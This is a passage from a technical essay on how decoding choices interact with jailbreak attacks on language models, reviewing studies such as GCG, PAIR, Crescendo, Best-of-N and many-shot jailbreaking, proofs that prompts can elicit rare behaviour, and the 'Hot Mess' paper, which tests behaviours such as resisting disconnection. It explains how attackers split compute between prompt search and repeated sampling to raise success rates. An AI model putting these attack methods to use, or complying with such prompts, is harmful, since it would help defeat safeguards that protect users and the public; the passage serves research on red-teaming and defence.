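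An answer of several hundred tokens, however, has many chances for a near-tie between tokens, and one can be enough to change the text. When Gond and colleagues compared batched answers with answers generated alone, the two often matched for hundreds of tokens but usually diverged almost immediately after the first different token. Most such differences are harmless, like the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. Some may not be, and in Larsen's study 5% to 12% of harmful requests got different labels at temperature 0, though part of that came from the judge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are more vulnerable, because an early rounding difference can change the whole chain of thought.

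An operator testing for batch effects can easily miss them. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's bf16 runs, batching had no effect on sequences of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, it changed more than half of the gaps between the model's top two tokens in batches of 8 and 16, but none in batches of 32. They also trained the model with a penalty on small gaps. On a set of maths problems, this cut token changes by 35% and lowered the share of answers that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

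### When the top-ranked answer is the harmful one

Removing sampling noise and rounding differences leaves the model's top-ranked answers, some of which are wrong or harmful. The five requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully under greedy decoding were plainly worded harmful questions with no jailbreak. Innocent questions can lead to the same kind of failure. Suppose 10,000 people ask which dose of a medicine is safe, and the model's top-ranked answer, given in 60% of samples, is a dangerous dose. Sampling would misinform about 6,000 of them, while greedy decoding would misinform all 10,000. If the dangerous answer instead came up in 30% of samples and ranked below the correct one, greedy decoding would cut the number misinformed from about 3,000 to none.

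Failures of the greedy answer are easier for developers to find because they show up the first time anyone tests the prompt, whereas a failure that happens once in 10,000 draws can go unnoticed in a test of ten. No decoder setting can change the ranking that produced the greedy failure. That takes a change to the model or the instructions around it, though a filter that checks the model's answers can still catch the failure.

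### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

How much of a model's error would go away if its randomness did? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, borrow a tool from statistics that splits error into a part that stays the same across runs and a part that varies:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. They call the share of error that comes from variance the "error-incoherence":

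error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value close to 1 means its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent. The paper's main results use a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities, but the Brier score, which it also uses, is easier to work through. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct answer, each written as a list of probabilities over the options.

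If a model answers a question with either the right option or one particular wrong option, and picks the wrong one with probability w, its average error is 2w, because a wrong pick is at squared distance 2 from the right answer. The average answer puts weight w on the wrong option, so the bias term is 2w² and the variance is 2w(1 − w). Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is therefore 1 − w. If greedy decoding picks the more frequent option, the error becomes 0 when w is below 1/2 and 2 when w is above 1/2.

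| Chance of the wrong option, w | Error when sampling | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Error when greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 2 |

In the last row, greedy decoding removes all the variance, but the total error still goes up because the model now makes the mistake every time. Zero variance doesn't indicate whether the answers are good.

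Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. The tasks covered graduate-level science, general knowledge, real software bugs and safety-related behaviour, such as whether the model would resist being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers per question. When they sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. They also split the answers to each science question by reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

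Greedy decoding would not necessarily fix most errors on long tasks. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers put ten different sets of worked examples in front of each question and drew three answers for each set. Greedy decoding would remove the variance between the three draws but leave the variance between the ten sets. In a more direct test, they trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function, and ran these models with greedy decoding from 4,096 starting points. Variance made up a larger share of the errors in larger models, even though the decoding added no noise.

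The paper drew a good deal of criticism, mostly for its conclusions about future AI. According to its abstract, advanced systems may cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that "incoherence" in the paper's sense has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a bias of 10^−6 and a variance of 10^−3 would count as extremely incoherent while hardly ever failing. In the formula above, 1 − w likewise approaches 1 as mistakes become rare, so the measure describes the kind of error that remains but not the amount.

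RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the researchers replied under the post that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But those two settings are thin support for a claim about large models, because one was the imitation task, with models of at most 5 million parameters, and the other was a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models. The team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised its summary, which now calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and the effect of long reasoning the most robust finding.

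Longer reasoning may go with more scattered answers because of how the questions are built. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of a question's options, while a long chain can plausibly reach more of them. The correlation would then appear whichever model answered the questions, so it would be weaker evidence about the models.

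Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers per science question from o4-mini, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and compared the groups. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. Averaging therefore reduces the varying part of the error but not the systematic part, whereas greedy decoding can turn a varying error into a systematic one. But averaging needs many answers to the same question, and the researchers note that it is impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone.

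### What greedy decoding costs

Voting over several answers only helps if they differ, so it can't help under greedy decoding. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of samples. A majority vote over 101 independent samples would be right about 98% of the time if all the wrong samples gave the same answer, and more often if they didn't. Greedy decoding produces a single chain of reasoning, and one badly chosen token early on can lead it to the wrong answer every time.

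Greedy decoding also tends to produce repetitive text. Once a phrase has appeared two or three times, the most probable next step is often to repeat it again, and without noise nothing breaks the loop. Long reasoning gives a loop more chances to start. Qwen3's developers recommend sampling for its reasoning mode, with a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95, the settings Hägele and colleagues used. The model's published instructions advise against greedy decoding in this mode because it can lead to worse performance and endless repetition. In its developer guide for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, Google likewise advised keeping the temperature at 1 and warned that lower values could cause looping or weaker reasoning. These recommendations are for particular models and come without published comparisons showing how large the loss is.

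Greedy decoding removes variety, so a user who asks for an opening line in each of ten separate requests gets the same line ten times. Gond and colleagues cite this as a reason to make determinism optional, since it is needed for audits and software tests but unwelcome in creative work.

An operator who mainly wants repeatable answers can keep sampling with a fixed seed instead of switching to greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal note that this makes only the sampling repeatable, and that removing the rounding differences still requires batch-invariant kernels. With both in place, sending a prompt again returns the same answer, so repeats add no risk as long as the user can't change the seed. Across many different prompts, however, the share of harmful answers is the same as with ordinary sampling, and a prompt that produces a harmful answer will produce it every time.

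People who run an open model on their own machines control the decoder completely. With hosted models, the provider decides which settings to offer, and for some reasoning models it offers none. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its API accepted only the default temperature of 1. A company building a product on such a model can't switch to greedy decoding, so it has to manage repeated-draw risk in other ways, such as limiting retries or checking each answer before showing it.

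## Failures caused by chosen prompts

A model computes its logits from all the text in its context, so changing the wording of a prompt changes the logits before the decoder uses them. With enough of the right changes, the token that opens a compliant answer gets a higher logit than the one that opens a refusal, and greedy decoding will then write the harmful answer.

### Why a prompt can do what noise rarely does

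At a given temperature, sampling noise has the same size for every prompt. At T = 1, it often reverses a gap of 1 logit and almost never reverses a gap of 15. The effect of changing a prompt's wording has no fixed size. In the two-choice example, the chosen prompt moved the gap by 8 logits.

The sampler also draws new noise for each token, while a prompt stays in the context and affects every token. Suppose a harmful answer requires the model to choose a compliant token over a refusing one at five points, and the compliant token trails by 3 logits each time. At T = 1, the sampler picks the compliant token with probability 0.047 at each point, so it does so at all five about once in 4 million tries. If a prompt shifts every gap by 6 logits, the compliant token leads by 3 each time. The probability is then 0.953 at each point and 0.78 for all five, or 1 under greedy decoding.

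### Searching for a compliant opening

People have found many effective prompts by hand, for example by asking the model to play a character or by writing in a language that its safety training hardly covered. Optimised attacks search for prompts automatically. The search usually scores each prompt by the probability of a short opening that agrees to the request, because the attacker doesn't yet have the harmful answer and so can't measure its probability.

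Call the opening a, and let q be the chance that an answer turns out harmful once it has begun with a. Then

h(x) ≥ P(a | x) · q

Safety training mostly affects whether an answer starts as a refusal, so q, the probability that an answer is harmful given that it starts with the opening a, is often high already, and the search only has to raise P(a | x). Suppose q is 0.9 and the search raises P(a | x) from one in a million to 0.6. The probability of harm then rises from roughly one in a million, if harmful answers rarely begin any other way, to at least 0.54.

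Greedy decoding is certain to write the entire opening once the opening's probability exceeds one half. That probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Since no factor exceeds 1, every factor must also be above one half, which makes each token the top-ranked choice. Below that point, greedy decoding may give the attacker nothing, even if the search has made compliance 10,000 times more likely, whereas an attacker who can sample benefits from every increase.

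*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes most prompt optimisers as a loop that proposes changed prompts, tests them and keeps the best. The best-known optimiser, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to estimate which changes are worth testing, so it needs access to the weights. ("Greedy" here refers to keeping the best candidate, not to greedy decoding.) Other attacks need only the model's replies and use a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal.

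Beyer and colleagues point out that these attacks typically target a single greedy answer. The search often proposes changes at random, so it may find a working prompt on one run and miss it on the next. But greedy decoding has no sampling noise, so a prompt that works once will work every time, apart from rounding differences.

### How a rare behaviour becomes a likely one

In practice, searches for prompts that elicit harmful behaviour often succeed. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a model is capable of a harmful behaviour at all, a prompt that elicits it always exists and needn't be long.

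They treat the model as a probability distribution P over texts, and split it into two parts:

P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good

We can think of a language model as two authors, one badly behaved and one well-behaved. One of them writes each text from start to finish, and it is the badly behaved one with probability α. Alignment training makes α small. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good), and the model's behaviour is the average score of its sentences.

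The prompt serves as evidence about which author is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s the odds on the bad author are

[α / (1 − α)] · [P_bad(s) / P_good(s)]

so text that the bad author would plausibly write and the good one wouldn't raises the odds. How fast they rise depends on a number β. Let the bad author write any number of sentences and then one more, and take the logarithm of how much likelier that next sentence is under P_bad than under P_good. The average of this logarithm, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two authors' next sentences, must always exceed β. Wolf and colleagues also assume that the bad author's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever text comes first.

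The proof has four steps.

1. Over n sentences from the bad author, the average log-ratio is a sum of n terms, each above β, so it exceeds nβ. Some particular sequence of n sentences must be at least as high as the average. Use that sequence as the prompt.
2. For this prompt, P_good(s)/P_bad(s) is below exp(−nβ).
3. The model's average score after the prompt then differs from the bad author's by at most 2 · (1 − α)/α · exp(−nβ), because the good author has almost no weight left.
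4. Pick any small ε. When n reaches (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β, the difference is below ε, so the model's average score is below γ + ε.

Suppose α = 10^−6, β = 5, and each sentence adds exactly β to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The odds then rise from one in a million to 1 in 6,700 after one sentence, 1 in 45 after two, 3.3 to 1 after three and 485 to 1 after four. Making α a thousand times smaller would lengthen the required prompt by less than a sentence and a half. Because that length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it gives little protection in this model.

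To estimate realistic values of α and β, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it in place of the bad author, since nobody can extract the real components from a trained model. Across their Llama experiments, ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, these ranges give prompt lengths of two to seven sentences. When they fed text written by the disagreeable copy to the ordinary chat model, it began to behave badly after a few sentences, close to the three that their fitted values predicted. Putting an instruction to behave well before the text delayed this by about one sentence.

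They also found that β was about five times smaller in a version of the model without alignment training. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, and that these two effects would partly cancel. For example, the odds become even after 1.2 sentences when α = 0.01 and β = 4, and after 1.4 sentences when α = 10^−12 and β = 20, although the bad author is ten billion times rarer in the second case.

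The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, meaning one above zero, but the theorem requires more. A model that ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence one time in a million has a positive probability of harmful behaviour, yet no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't cover this model because it contains no bad author who keeps writing badly, so one harmful sentence doesn't make the next more likely to be harmful. A softmax sampler gives every string a positive probability, but this doesn't show that every string has a prompt that makes it likely.

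The counterexample is extreme because real models respond to their prompts, but the assumption that the bad component stays bad under every prompt is also strong. A model that has learned to write a villain's dialogue may still drop that voice when the text turns into a real request. The experiment tested agreeableness, a mild trait, and the appendix tested hostility to immigration. Neither is evidence about dangerous instructions. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and a harmful answer usually needs many.

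Wolf and colleagues remark that the prompts in their theorem also work against greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, because the whole model converges to the bad component. This is plausible when the bad component behaves badly nearly all the time. But the theorem's assumption concerns an average score, and even a component with a negative average can have a well-behaved sentence as its most likely one, which greedy decoding might pick.

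Another extension covers a decoder that draws n answers and keeps the one with the best behaviour score. The bound on the number of sentences an attacker needs then rises by only (ln n)/β, or about 1.4 for a thousand answers when β = 5. This result also requires a bad component that almost never behaves well. If that component behaved well in 20% of its answers, the best of a thousand would almost always be good.

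### Which answers some prompt can produce

Bhargava and colleagues drop the two authors and start from greedy decoding. They borrow their terms from control theory, the study of how to steer a system with inputs, and treat the prompt as the control input, which makes the prompt-writer the controller. Some text x_0 is already in place, and the prompt-writer adds a string u in front of it. An output y is reachable from x_0 if some u makes greedy decoding produce y. (Simply writing y into the prompt-writer's own text doesn't count.)

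Nobody can test every output, so k-ε controllability is defined statistically, on a collection of pairs. Each pair contains a starting text and a target output. A model is k-ε controllable on that collection if at most a fraction ε of the targets cannot be reached with any prompt of k tokens or fewer. For example, a model is 10-0.03 controllable if prompts of ten tokens or fewer can reach 97% of the targets.

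They measured this on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, using starting texts from Wikipedia and a single target token. They searched for prompts of up to three tokens with their own method and for prompts of four to ten tokens with GCG.

| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really comes next in the article | over 97% in all three models |
| Each of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | at least 85% in all three models |
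| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The last row covers the hardest test, and the search did worst there, failing for more than half the targets. Among the targets it reached, the model's original ranking made little difference. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the top choice with four prompt tokens or fewer, so a token's low probability under one prompt gives little assurance that it will be unlikely under others.

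All of these figures are lower bounds, because a search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10^48 ten-token prompts. A failed search therefore doesn't show that no prompt would work. Proofs that no prompt works exist only for a single attention layer, the component that passes information between tokens. Bhargava and colleagues show that the layer can't produce an output if the existing text pulls too strongly away from it. The threshold rises in proportion to the prompt's length, so the proof rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts.

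A single token is a modest target, though it may be the token that matters when the first token decides between refusal and compliance. The three models date from 2023, and Bhargava and colleagues did not test refusals, so the table doesn't show how hard it is to elicit a compliant token that safety training has made less likely.

Under greedy decoding, short prompts cannot produce most long outputs. Each prompt has one answer, so prompts of up to ten tokens can produce at most about 10^48 different answers, while there are about 10^96 possible answers of twenty tokens. This limit offers little protection, because an attacker needs only one wording of the harmful answer.

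A stronger-sounding result comes from Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They prove this for the building block that most modern language models repeat, which first normalises its input, then applies some continuous function f, and finally adds the original input back:

g(x) = x + f(N(x))

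Here N is the normalisation, which bounds the length of vectors, so f(N(x)) is bounded too, say by M. For the block to output a target y, we need an x with x = y − f(N(x)). The right-hand side is never longer than M plus the length of y, so it maps a ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map of a ball into itself has a fixed point, which is the x we need. Stacking surjective blocks gives a surjective network. The proof works for any continuous f, so no training procedure can avoid the result without changing the architecture.

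The model scores each token by how well the network's final output vector matches the token's own vector. If the network is surjective, meaning it can produce any vector, then some input makes it produce one that points far along a chosen token's direction. That token becomes the greedy choice, provided its vector matches itself better than it matches any other token's vector. Surjectivity is therefore a stronger property than the positive probability that softmax gives every token, which only means that the token can appear by chance.

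The inputs in the theorem are continuous vectors, but a typed prompt can use only the vectors in the model's embedding table, one for each token in the vocabulary. The x that Brouwer's theorem supplies will almost always lie between those vectors, where no text corresponds to it. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts. The theorems also describe a single pass that produces all the output vectors at once, whereas a chatbot generates one token at a time and reads its own output back in. Jiang and Haghtalab's demonstration on GPT-2 also used a single pass. By choosing input vectors freely, they made the model's last layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model was trained.

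The result therefore concerns people who can feed vectors directly into a model. They are usually running an open model on their own machine, so they could also change its weights. The result matters more for systems whose inputs are already nearly continuous. Jiang and Haghtalab extend it to a common design for robot controllers, where almost any sequence of actions has some sequence of sensor readings that would cause it.

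The existence of an input also doesn't establish how hard it is to find, and the attacker has to know the target output in advance. Someone who already has the text of a dangerous recipe gains little by making a model repeat it. The short compliant opening is again the exception, since the attacker knows it beforehand and the model supplies the rest.

None of these results proves that a particular chat model must fail on some typed prompt. For inputs made of real tokens, the evidence is empirical. It comes from searches that succeed on many of their targets and from jailbreaks such as the stock templates that Kapoor and colleagues tried.

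### Changing the decoder

If a prompt has made the harmful answer the top-ranked one, the usual decoder settings can't prevent it, because none of them changes the ranking. Top-k and top-p sampling always keep the top token, and lowering the temperature makes it more likely.

Raising the temperature makes the harmful output less likely, and a high enough temperature would stop the attack, but only by making all of the model's text incoherent. For example, a token that leads 50,000 others by 15 logits each has a probability of 0.985 at T = 1 but 0.035 at T = 2, so the model could no longer write any coherent recipe, safe or dangerous.

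Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much sampling temperature affects four attacks. In PAIR and TAP, a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure, with TAP exploring several branches at once. Crescendo works up to a harmful request over several turns, and Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of the request. They tested five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and judged the responses with versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to label harmful content.

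Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 when testing the finished prompts changed attack success by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The attacks peaked at different temperatures, but their ranking stayed the same. The temperature used while searching for the prompts also made little difference for the smaller models, changing success by at most 14 points. For the 70-billion-parameter model, success rose mildly with search temperature, by up to 18 points.

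More noise raises the success rate of some prompts and lowers that of others, as in the two-choice example, so the overall rate for a mixed collection could move either way. The main experiments used only 50 runs per setting, five for each of 10 requests. Even if all 50 were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two success rates near 50% would be about 20 points, so an 18-point change could be chance, and a real effect of that size could go unnoticed. (An appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 requests, which matches neither the 10 in the main text nor the 100 harmful requests in the test set.) The measurements are consistent with the argument from ranking but too imprecise to confirm it.

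The judge's temperature affected the results more than the target's. Monteuuis and colleagues counted a prompt as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict k times in a row. Raising k from 1 to 10 cut the success rate by 12 to 24 points with the judge at T = 0.5 and had no effect with the judge at T = 0. Success rates were 15 to 54 points lower with the judge at T = 1 than at T = 0. The largest drop was for Crescendo at k = 10, from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction describes this 54-point difference as an inflation of the success rate, but the detailed results show a decrease.

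They interpret the falling rates as a correction that removes verdicts that flagged answers by chance. It could equally be an overcorrection, since a noisy judge may not flag an answer ten times out of ten even when it is harmful. If each verdict had a 0.91 probability of flagging a successful Crescendo answer, requiring ten unanimous verdicts would by itself lower Crescendo's rate from 86% to about 33%. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

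The flat results with the judge at T = 0 also suggest that all ten verdicts were on the same stored answer. The target was sampling at T = 0.5, so ten fresh answers would have varied, and some prompts would have failed at least once even with a perfectly consistent judge. The drop from one verdict to ten therefore measures how consistent the judge is, and is weak evidence of how often a prompt works when sent again.

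### Bans that hold for every prompt

Before sampling each token, a decoder can set to zero the probability of any token that would complete a string on a fixed list of banned strings. The list doesn't depend on the logits, so the banned strings never appear, whatever the prompt. Top-p sampling can also remove a compliant token, but a chosen prompt can restore it by changing the logits.

Blocking specific strings during decoding is a narrow exception to the claim that no decoding choice removes these failures. The check has to run on the text rather than the tokens, because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. More seriously, the same meaning can still be expressed in strings that aren't blocked. If ten words in an instruction each have three interchangeable versions, the instruction can be written in 59,049 ways, even before anyone translates it, misspells it or puts it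 in code.

The ban also redistributes the probability of the banned wording among the others. Suppose a chosen prompt gives one compliant opening a probability of 0.5, another 0.3 and a refusal 0.2. Banning the most likely opening raises the other to 0.6 and the refusal to 0.4, so the model still complies under greedy decoding.

A list of permitted outputs gives a much stronger guarantee than a list of forbidden ones. If the customer-service agent from the earlier example may only choose among looking up the order, escalating the case and asking for clarification, no prompt can make it deny the request or write a bomb recipe. A prompt can still make it pick the wrong one of the three, for example by escalating every case. A general-purpose chatbot can't use such a list, because its users want free text.

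Filters that judge meaning cover more wordings. Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that safety training isn't a sufficient defence, and contrast it with methods that check the model's output. But a filter that judges meaning is usually another trained model that makes its own errors, and an attacker can search for an answer that gets past the filter as well as a prompt that gets past the original model.

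## Attackers who combine varied prompts with repeated draws

An attacker needs only one harmful answer, so they can send a request in many slightly different forms and draw several answers to each. The attack is limited by the number of varied prompts, N, and the number of answers to each, M. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets at least one harmful answer within these limits.

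The easiest way to vary a prompt is with an augmentation, a random change to its wording or characters that keeps the request readable. Examples include swapping letters and adding stray capitals. Augmentation requires no search and no access to the model's weights.

### Why the two budgets aren't interchangeable

Take one request, and let p be the harm probability of a randomly augmented version of it. All M answers to that version are harmless with probability (1 − p)^M. Averaging this over the possible augmentations gives the chance that one version fails completely, so an attack with N independent versions succeeds with probability

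1 − (E[(1 − p)^M])^N

where E is the average over augmentations. Suppose an attacker can afford 100 answers. In one case, a tenth of the versions have a harm probability of 0.6, because a harmful answer is the top-ranked one, and the rest have 0. In the other case, every version has a harm probability of 0.06, which is the same on average.

| Versions, N | Answers to each, M | Success if a tenth of versions have p = 0.6 | Success if all versions have p = 0.06 |
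|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 1, greedy | 0.99997 | 0 |

When versions of a prompt differ in how often they produce harmful answers, an attacker who draws all 100 answers from one version may pick one that rarely works. If every answer takes the same effort, drawing one answer per version is never worse than any other split. Repeated draws are useless under greedy decoding, but an attacker can still succeed by finding a version whose greedy answer is harmful.

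If the attacker draws one answer per version, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − E[p])^N, so for a given N only the average harm probability over versions matters. Varying the prompt helps this attacker only if it raises that average.

### Best-of-N

The best-known attack of this kind draws one answer from each altered version of a prompt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and scrambled letters within words, capitalised letters at random and replaced some characters. They sent up to 10,000 versions of each request at temperature 1, stopping at the first harmful answer. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete.

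Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of requests within 100 versions of each request, and to 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o did so for 89% within 10,000. When each request was made once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

Some of this success would have come from repetition alone. To find out how much, Hughes and colleagues also sent the unchanged requests 500 times each.

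| Model | 500 augmented versions | 500 answers to the unchanged request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | about 19% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | about 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | about 7% |

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" suggests that augmentation works by adding variety to the model's outputs. But when the model answers each augmented version only once, the attacker's chance of success depends only on the average chance of a harmful answer across versions, so the augmentations must also have raised that average for many requests. If an unchanged request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, at least one of 500 draws will succeed about 0.5% of the time. If garbling the text raises the average chance to 1 in 500, that figure rises to about 63%.

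The attack kept most of its effectiveness when the researchers reran it at temperature 0, which removes sampling noise. Success rates on text models fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, with the smallest drop for Claude 3 Opus and the largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rounding differences on the servers may still have added a little variation, but the researchers consider this a small contributor.

The successful prompts were not very reliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1, it worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. (Their overall average for text is about 20% in the introduction, 30% in the results and 32% in a table caption. The six per-model figures average 29%.) At temperature 0, the prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

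Greedy decoding should produce this split because it gives every prompt a harm probability of 0 or 1. The average success rate at temperature 0 is therefore roughly the share of winning prompts whose greedy answer is harmful. This rate was 50% for Claude 3 Opus and 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fits with Opus losing almost nothing in the greedy rerun and Gemini losing the most.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness in the system and doesn't discover reliable harmful patterns. That seems too strong for the Claude models. If every version of a request were equally likely to produce a harmful response, the winning prompt for a request that took 300 attempts to break would work again about once in 300 tries. Nearly half of the successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 100 attempts, yet the winning prompts worked again 46% of the time, which suggests that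 many of them were much better than the average version.

An attacker can also start from a better prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With 100 examples, it succeeded on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding random augmentation raised the success rate to 74% within 274 versions, while augmentation alone needed about 6,000 to reach the same rate. The examples probably narrow the logit gap that random changes and sampling noise must overcome.

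### Random changes under greedy decoding

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) sent 25 randomly changed versions of each of 450 harmful requests to 17 models. Some changes inserted a string of random characters, and others edited, inserted or deleted individual characters, with 5% of the prompt's length affected. The main experiments used greedy decoding, which makes it easier to separate the effect of these changes from that of sampling randomness.

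To limit the judge's false positives, the researchers counted a request as broken only if the share of flagged answers passed a threshold. They set the thresholds using human labels for 1,220 examples. On Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, random changes raised the success rate by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points compared with a single greedy answer to the unchanged request. Character-level changes worked better than inserted strings, and at least twice as well on some models.

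The results were different with sampling turned on. Raising the temperature to 0.7 or 1 and drawing 25 answers to the unchanged request increased the success rate. Adding random changes mostly lowered it again, though deleting characters still helped against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. This looks inconsistent with Best-of-N, where augmentation beat plain resampling at T = 1 on every model. The two studies differ in their models, the strength of the changes and the number of attempts. The threshold may matter too, since it can discard a request that produced one harmful answer in 25, which Best-of-N would count as a success.

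### Splitting the budget between searching and sampling

Optimised attacks such as GCG use almost all their computation on the search, then generate one greedy answer at the end. Beyer and colleagues asked how much an attacker would gain by moving some of this computation to sampling. They ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved every intermediate prompt, sampled answers to each at T = 0.7, and measured all computation in arithmetic operations.

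One GCG step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens, and across the five attacks a step takes as much as sampling 35 to 392 answers. With the same amount of computation, adding sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. An attacker who sampled could cause the same amount of harm as the standard attack with as little as one-hundredth of the computation. The plans that matched the standard attack with the least computation drew 100 to 200 answers. It made little difference whether the attacker drew them all at the end or spread them over the search.

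The table gives GCG's success rates after 250 steps. The last column is the success rate that 50 answers would reach if every request had the harm probability in the first column.

| Model | 1 answer | 50 answers | 50 answers if all requests were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.20 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover from a compliant opening | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
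| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Circuit breakers are a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own internal activations when they lead towards harmful text. Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 after one answer but less safe after 50. Angell and colleagues found a similar reversal without attack strings.

A short search followed by many sampled answers can succeed more often than a full search followed by one, and use less compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, five GCG steps followed by 50 sampled answers succeeded on 46% of requests and took about as much compute as generating 510 answers. The full 250 steps followed by one answer succeeded on 37% and took about as much compute as generating 23,000 answers.

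However, sampling can't entirely replace the search for an optimised prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, drawing 1,000 answers per request with no attack string succeeded on 65% of requests, compared with 79% for 50 answers with the optimised prompt. Raising the temperature didn't make up the difference, because success peaked near T = 1 and dropped sharply above it as the text became incoherent.

Beyer and colleagues also searched for prompts that work better with repeated sampling. The usual search makes one compliant opening more likely, while theirs makes only the first token more random, spreading its probability over as many tokens as possible so that the model is no longer nearly certain to begin with a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new search did worse than the usual one with a single answer (29% against 37%) but better with 50 answers (84% against 79%). After only five search steps, the new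 search reached 64% with 50 answers and the usual one reached 46%.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

In the GCG results, drawing 50 answers per request always broke fewer requests than it would have if all requests were equally hard. Attacks on easy requests succeed in the first few attempts, and the later attempts go to the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues found that the hard requests are often the same for different models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

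Success rates for larger attacks can be forecast by fitting a power law, in which −log(success rate) falls as a fixed power of N, the number of prompt versions tried. On text models, fits to the first 1,000 versions predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a law of this kind from the differences between requests. Let P be the chance that one answer to a randomly chosen request is safe, so P is 1 minus the harm probability. All k independent answers are safe with probability P^k. Averaging over requests gives the share that an attacker has still not broken after k answers:

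1 − Π_k = E[P^k]

Here Π_k is the attack success rate. For large k, only the safest requests contribute, since even a request with P = 0.99 has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of producing no failure in 1,000 draws. The shape of the curve at large k therefore depends on how many requests have P close to its largest value.

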